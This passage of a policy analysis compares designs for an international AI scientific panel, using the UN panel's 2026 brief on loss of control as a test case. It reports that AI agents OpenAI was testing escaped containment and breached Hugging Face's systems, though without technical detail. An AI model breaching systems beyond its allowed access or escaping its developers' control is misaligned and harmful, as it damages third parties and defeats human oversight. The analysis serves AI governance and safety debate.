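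The exclusion of military AI caused difficulty only over biological and chemical weapons. The panel discussed whether AI could help private groups make them, but it considered the same danger outside its mandate where armed forces were involved, even though much of the underlying science is the same.

### A definition without makers

Eryk Salvaggio, writing for Tech Policy Press, criticised the panel for describing AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and leaving out the people who build them. He compared this wording with earlier official definitions:

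| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Describes the system as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define them | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit"; no source given | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit"; no source given | Yes |
| UN Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | No |

Salvaggio argues that policymakers who rely on this definition will overlook human responsibility. He also objects that the panel calls data a machine's "experience", which makes software sound like a person. He connects the wording with Bengio's concern about catastrophic risk. That connection is possible, but 40 people agreed to the text, and the OECD had already removed the reference to humans setting a system's objectives from its own definition in 2023.

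He is right about the definition, but his broader charge that the report erases human responsibility is too strong. As he acknowledges, the panel wrote elsewhere that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, and it repeatedly discussed the few companies that develop the leading models. Still, a ministry might copy the definition into a law without this context. The panel could add one sentence to the definition saying that people design these systems and choose their objectives.

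The panel does not seem to have replied. At the launch two weeks before the article appeared, Bengio said that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". This suggests that he would not defend the omission, but his remark does not correct the text.

### Can the account be shared without the United States?

Guterres presented the report as evidence available to every government, although the panel's website offers the full text only in English and French and the executive summary in six languages. The account is shared in that sense, but it is harder to say that governments accept it. The United States had voted against the panel's appointment in February, and it sent only a working-level delegation to Geneva, where a White House adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

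The panel has two American members, but the US government's absence matters more for its access to evidence. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. A US government centre has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before release. With the government's support, the panel might at least have asked for a summary of the results.

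China supports the panel, which has two Chinese members, but is also building its own organisation. According to the Washington Examiner's opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, ten days after the Dialogue opened, to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States was not among them. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and China presents itself as a partner that will help countries build their own AI.

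The Chinese-led organisation therefore competes with the UN for governments' attention but is not a second scientific panel. It may attract developing countries that want technology more than reports. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and some thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments. The risk to the UN Panel would grow if the organisation began to publish its own assessments, because governments could then choose the account they preferred.

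Rival countries can still agree on some issues. On 2 September, G20 innovation ministers, with both the United States and China taking part, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies covering investment, standards and skills. They could agree on these subjects without settling how dangerous AI is, the question that most needs a shared account of the evidence.

The panel may also lose its main audience. Its members have three-year terms, but Tanner and colleagues report that governments have authorised only one more Dialogue, for May 2027. Unless governments authorise more, the panel must still produce a report every year but will have no Dialogue at which to present it.

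## What would each design have changed?

The designs differ most in who could start or stop a report. Few would have given experts more access to what companies know.

The table compares the UN Panel with seven earlier designs. It lists the two reports of the two-track proposal separately. For GPAI, it uses the 2024 rules because GPAI's founders left most of these choices open in 2020. The entries for the zero draft and Rev1 rely on summaries by CADE and on passages quoted by Morse and colleagues.

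| Design | Who appoints the experts | Who sets the questions | Who approves the text | Scope | Frequency | Access to company information | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, 2018 | Not specified | Members, through requests | Not specified | AI and its effects, from six perspectives | On request | Not specified; industry takes part | Not specified |
| GPAI, 2024 rules | Governments nominate; secretariat can invite others | Plenary of governments | Plenary, by consensus | Policy analysis, tools, practical projects | No fixed cycle | Not specified; business experts take part | OECD budget, fees, gifts |
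| IPAIS, 2023 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | AI safety and security | "Regularly" | Voluntary sharing; trade secrets protected | Stable base; source not specified |
| Two-track: UN report, 2024 | Not specified | Governments | Governments and scientists | Risks and benefits | Every few years | Not specified | Not specified |
| Two-track: yearly report, 2024 | Not specified | Academics; governments may endorse | Academics | Risks of advanced AI | At least yearly | Trusted intermediaries | Long-term; source not specified |
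| Recommendation 1, 2024 | Not specified; open nominations | Steering committee | Panel; steering committee reviews | Capabilities, opportunities, risks, uncertainties | Yearly, quarterly and ad hoc | Not specified | Unpaid members; otherwise not specified |
| Zero draft, March 2025 | Secretary-General (20 experts); Assembly (40 advisers) | Expert Committee | Not specified; Expert Committee oversees outputs | Opportunities, risks, capabilities, impacts | Yearly report; technical briefs | Not specified | UN offices staff the secretariat; otherwise not specified |
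| Rev1, May 2025 | Committee of 20, half elected by governments | Panel; Plenary gives input | Not specified | Opportunities, risks, impacts | Yearly report; thematic briefs | Not specified | UN agencies support the secretariat; otherwise not specified |
| UN Panel, August 2025 | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Panel | Not specified; in practice, the panel | Opportunities, risks, impacts; non-military only | Yearly report; thematic briefs | Not specified | Existing UN resources; voluntary gifts |

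The later texts give much more detail on who appoints the experts, an issue governments argued over for months in 2025. They are no clearer about how the panel would get information from companies. Seven of the nine designs in the table, including all three UN texts from 2025, have no arrangement for this.

The General Assembly set no procedure for approving the panel's reports, which helped the panel because only its experts had the power to change the text. But the Assembly also didn't provide for access to company information, and the panel was worse off for having to work without it.

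### The brief of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The UN Panel released its first thematic brief, on this incident, on 21 September, 67 days after the disclosure.

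The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes its sources as disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This description mentions no private company records, and the panel's founding resolution gives it no right to demand them. The panel therefore probably worked from published material, although METR may have seen more than it published.

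Nobody at the UN reviewed or approved the findings, and the panel named no outside reviewers when it announced the brief. The UN General Assembly requires panel members to commit to drafting and reviewing, so they presumably checked each other's work. The panel called the text an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same link.

The brief is about loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines this as a situation in which people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control might be or how soon one might happen. It made no recommendations,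 but described safeguards from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments.

The press release was more strongly worded, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Government delegates could spend hours debating the word "unravelling" in an IPCC summary, but no government had the chance to debate it here.

#### The objections came afterwards

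Two weeks after the release, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson asked in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) why the panel had chosen this incident over others. They argued that the panel had treated a failure of secure design and oversight as a fault in the model, shifting responsibility away from the company that built and tested it. They also objected to language that attributes motives to software, although the panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour.

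In its press release, the panel acknowledges the company's part, calling overlooked cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident. But it describes the way developers train agents as the graver concern, so the critics are right about the emphasis. Both explanations can be true, since a company can train a system badly and also secure it badly. The critics' question about the choice of incident is harder to answer, because the panel has not published how it selects subjects.

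Tucker and colleagues also wanted the panel to put more weight on legal liability, which they considered sufficient grounds for action. The panel had described liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs. It added that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses might be too large for one company to cover. It could not have gone much further, because the General Assembly requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive". A panel under the 2018 mandate could have recommended stricter liability, because it was meant to guide policy.

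Reviewers normally raise objections like these before publication. Under the IPCC's rules, the authors would have had to consider each one and publish a reply. The UN Panel can still revise its unedited text, but it isn't required to reply to any of the objections.

### The same brief under nine sets of rules

In the next table, "stated" means the answer comes from the design's text or the UN's account of how the panel works. "Inferred" means it is a judgement about how the design would have worked.

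| Design | Who could have started the brief? | How soon could it have appeared? | Who could have blocked or changed it? | Would companies have shared more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, 2018 | A member, by requesting it (stated) | Some months after a request (inferred) | Members, by not requesting it (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
| GPAI, 2024 rules | The plenary, through its work programme (stated) | After six months or more (inferred) | Any single member, since approval requires consensus (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
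| IPAIS, 2023 | Its experts (inferred) | Within months (inferred) | Whoever governed the panel (inferred) | Possibly, in confidence (inferred) |
| Two-track: UN report | Governments (stated) | After several years (stated) | Governments (stated) | Probably not (inferred) |
| Two-track: yearly report | Academics (stated) | Within a year (stated) | Academics (stated) | Possibly, through an intermediary (inferred) |
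| Recommendation 1 | The steering committee (inferred) | Within months (inferred) | The panel, and perhaps the steering committee (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
| Zero draft | The Expert Committee (stated) | Within months (inferred) | The Expert Committee (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
| Rev1 | The panel (stated) | Within months (inferred) | Nobody outside the panel (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
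| UN Panel | The panel (stated) | 67 days after the disclosure (actual) | Nobody outside the panel (stated) | It apparently relied on published disclosures (inferred) |

#### Starting it

A panel under the Canadian Prime Minister's 2018 mandate would have produced reports "at the request of its members". Canada or France could have requested this report, so the rule probably wouldn't have prevented it. But a government would have had to ask publicly for a study of an American company's failure, which could have been awkward during, for example, a trade negotiation. The UN Panel's members chose the subject themselves, so no government had to decide whether to ask.

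The panel's right to publish briefs between annual reports rests on ambiguous wording. The resolution provides for one annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which could mean that briefs belong inside the report. In CADE's summary of Rev1, the briefs were in addition to the report. The United Nations treats them as separate publications on topics the panel chooses, and nobody seems to have objected. A government that disliked a future brief could still argue that it should have been part of the annual report.

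This right let the panel publish its brief in September instead of waiting for its next annual report, due in May 2027. The brief reached governments as their leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, and the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days later. The United Nations now calls the panel an "early-warning system", although negotiators had dropped early warning from its duties in the first draft.

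#### Finishing it

Faster rules would not have helped much, because the panel needed something to assess. METR's report, one of the panel's main sources, came out in August, and the panel released its brief between three and seven weeks later. A body like IPAIS could have started on the day of the disclosure, but it would have had to investigate the breach itself or rely on the companies' accounts.

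The IPCC's procedure would have been much too slow. Its two rounds of outside review alone normally take 112 days. Even if a draft had been ready on 16 July and revisions had taken no time, the reviews would have continued until 5 November. Governments would only then have begun to approve the summary.

Some products can be published faster than a brief. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), is dated 25 July, nine days after the disclosure. The OECD warns readers not to treat the entry's AI-written summary as its official view. An official could learn from the entry that something serious had happened, but would need an assessment to find out whether it was likely to happen again.

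An official GPAI report would have taken longer than the UN brief. GPAI's plenary, which meets twice a year, sees both the outline and the finished text, so the report would have taken at least six months if each step had waited for a meeting. An affiliated project would have avoided the plenary, but the experts would have had to find their own funding.

#### Blocking it

The United States belongs to GPAI, whose plenary approves reports by consensus, so it could have blocked an official report on OpenAI by itself, though there is no evidence that it would have wanted to. At the UN, it had already voted against the whole panel and could only criticise the brief.

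Rev1 would have changed less than its Plenary suggests. Governments could have complained about the brief at the Plenary, but they would have had no stated power to withdraw it. Any influence would have come later, through reappointments.

Recommendation 1 is the hardest design to judge, because the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI left the steering committee's membership and powers open. A committee of scientists might have improved the brief, while one that included governments or companies might have delayed its release until after leaders had left the Assembly.

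#### Learning more from the companies

Of these designs, IPAIS would have been the most likely to obtain unpublished records, because Suleyman and colleagues promised to protect companies' intellectual property. OpenAI might still have hesitated to share its records, because one of the seven authors runs its competitor Anthropic and the proposal had no rule to keep competitors from seeing each other's records. Even with such a rule, the panel might have learned more about the breach but been allowed to publish less.

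Pouget and colleagues wanted trusted intermediaries to pass information from companies to scientists. METR played a similar role by investigating the breach and publishing findings that the panel could cite, but no standing arrangement would have produced such an investigation.

This incident was also unusually easy for a panel without access to learn about, because it affected a second company that had its own reasons to speak publicly. If an agent had caused the same trouble entirely inside its developer's systems, the panel might never have heard of it. The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

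### Two seats in 40

The nationality limit allows each country at most 2 of the UN Panel's 40 seats, wherever the developers of the most advanced AI are based. The United States and China can together hold at most 4 seats, or 10%, although by the panel's figures they have 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

The limit also means the panel's members must come from at least 20 countries. They could come from at most 40, about a fifth of the UN's 193 member states, so most governments will have no national on the panel at any one time. Applicants for the first panel came from more than 140 countries.

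None of the other designs in the table has a limit of this kind. The limit makes the panel harder to dismiss as an American or Chinese project, which matters to governments that had no part in earlier initiatives. But the panel may have to pass over a third American specialist in the security of AI agents for someone who knows less about the subject. It can reduce this loss by setting up working groups and consulting outside experts informally. For the brief, the panel could use an investigation by METR, an American organisation, without giving METR a seat.

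The limit of two members per country is based on nationality, not employer, so at least two of the four members whom the Council on Foreign Relations counts at large American technology companies must be nationals of other countries. A separate limit of two members per affiliation restricts each company to 5% of the seats, but five companies could together hold a quarter. Governments therefore protected the panel more effectively against dominance by one country than against dominance by the industry.

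### The cost of a stable body

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates". Brookings' estimate for a stable international body, which draws on GPAI's experience, can be compared with what the UN Secretariat told governments in August 2025.

| | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of a stable international body | $5 million to $7 million | $25 million to $35 million |
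| Activities the Secretariat could price, from 2026 | $60,000 to $100,000 | $300,000 to $500,000 |
| Difference | $4.9 million to $6.9 million | $24.5 million to $34.7 million |

The priced activities amount to about 1% to 2% of the estimate. The funding shortfall is smaller than this suggests, because the Secretariat left out travel and anything it could not yet price, and UN offices lend the panel staff they already pay. A body of 40 unpaid experts may also need less money than Brookings assumed. But the programme that borrowed staff came from usually still pays for them, and the panel cannot be sure of keeping them.

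Donors have to cover any costs the UN cannot. If the four donors that Tucker and colleagues listed in July had to pay the whole estimated cost, they would pay an average of $1.25 million to $1.75 million each per year.

Dependence on donors also invites suspicion. Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties would not prove that anyone had influenced the brief, which was unflattering to OpenAI. But the panel could more easily answer the charge if it published its members' declarations of interest and the size of each gift.

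### Trade-offs, and designs that escape them

The brief is the clearest example of the trade-off between publishing quickly and getting governments to commit to the findings. The panel could publish within 67 days because no government had to agree to the text. But this also means no government has committed to the findings, so a minister who dislikes them can ignore them without contradicting anything the ministry has signed.

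Designs with two kinds of report come closest to avoiding this problem. Under the two-track proposal, academics could have assessed the incident quickly, and governments could have taken up the lasting lessons in the slower UN report. But the quick report would have come from outside the UN, so countries with no part in it might not have trusted it.

Morse and colleagues' Oxford proposal of 2025 would have avoided that weakness by keeping both reports in one body. They proposed a working group on capabilities and risks, and explicitly counted loss of control as a risk. The group could have published an ad hoc report as a preliminary draft if two-thirds of its members approved, and made it final after consulting the main expert committee. Governments would have voted only when the finding reached the annual report. Morse and colleagues say this structure "allows political intervention on topics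 of broad concern" but otherwise puts timely reports first. It seems the best of the designs for an incident like this one, although it also leaves the source of funding open.

Independence and secure funding are harder to combine. GPAI is the only design in the table with an assured budget, and its member governments approve its official reports. The designs that leave the text to experts rely on gifts or borrowed staff, or have no identified source of money. The difficulty is probably more political than logical, since governments prefer to pay for what they control. But the UN's radiation committee draws on the regular UN budget, and governments do not approve its text. The General Assembly could fund the UN Panel in the same way, but the panel would then depend on budget negotiations that include its opponents.

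Every design in the table faces a conflict between getting companies' secrets and letting outsiders check the evidence. Under IPAIS, a panel might have seen OpenAI's records, but readers would have had to trust its account of them. The UN Panel apparently relied on sources that readers can look up, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had decided what to disclose. An intermediary with a legal right to the records could ease the conflict by publishing a checked summary. Only national governments could grant that right, and for a company based in San Francisco, that means the US government.
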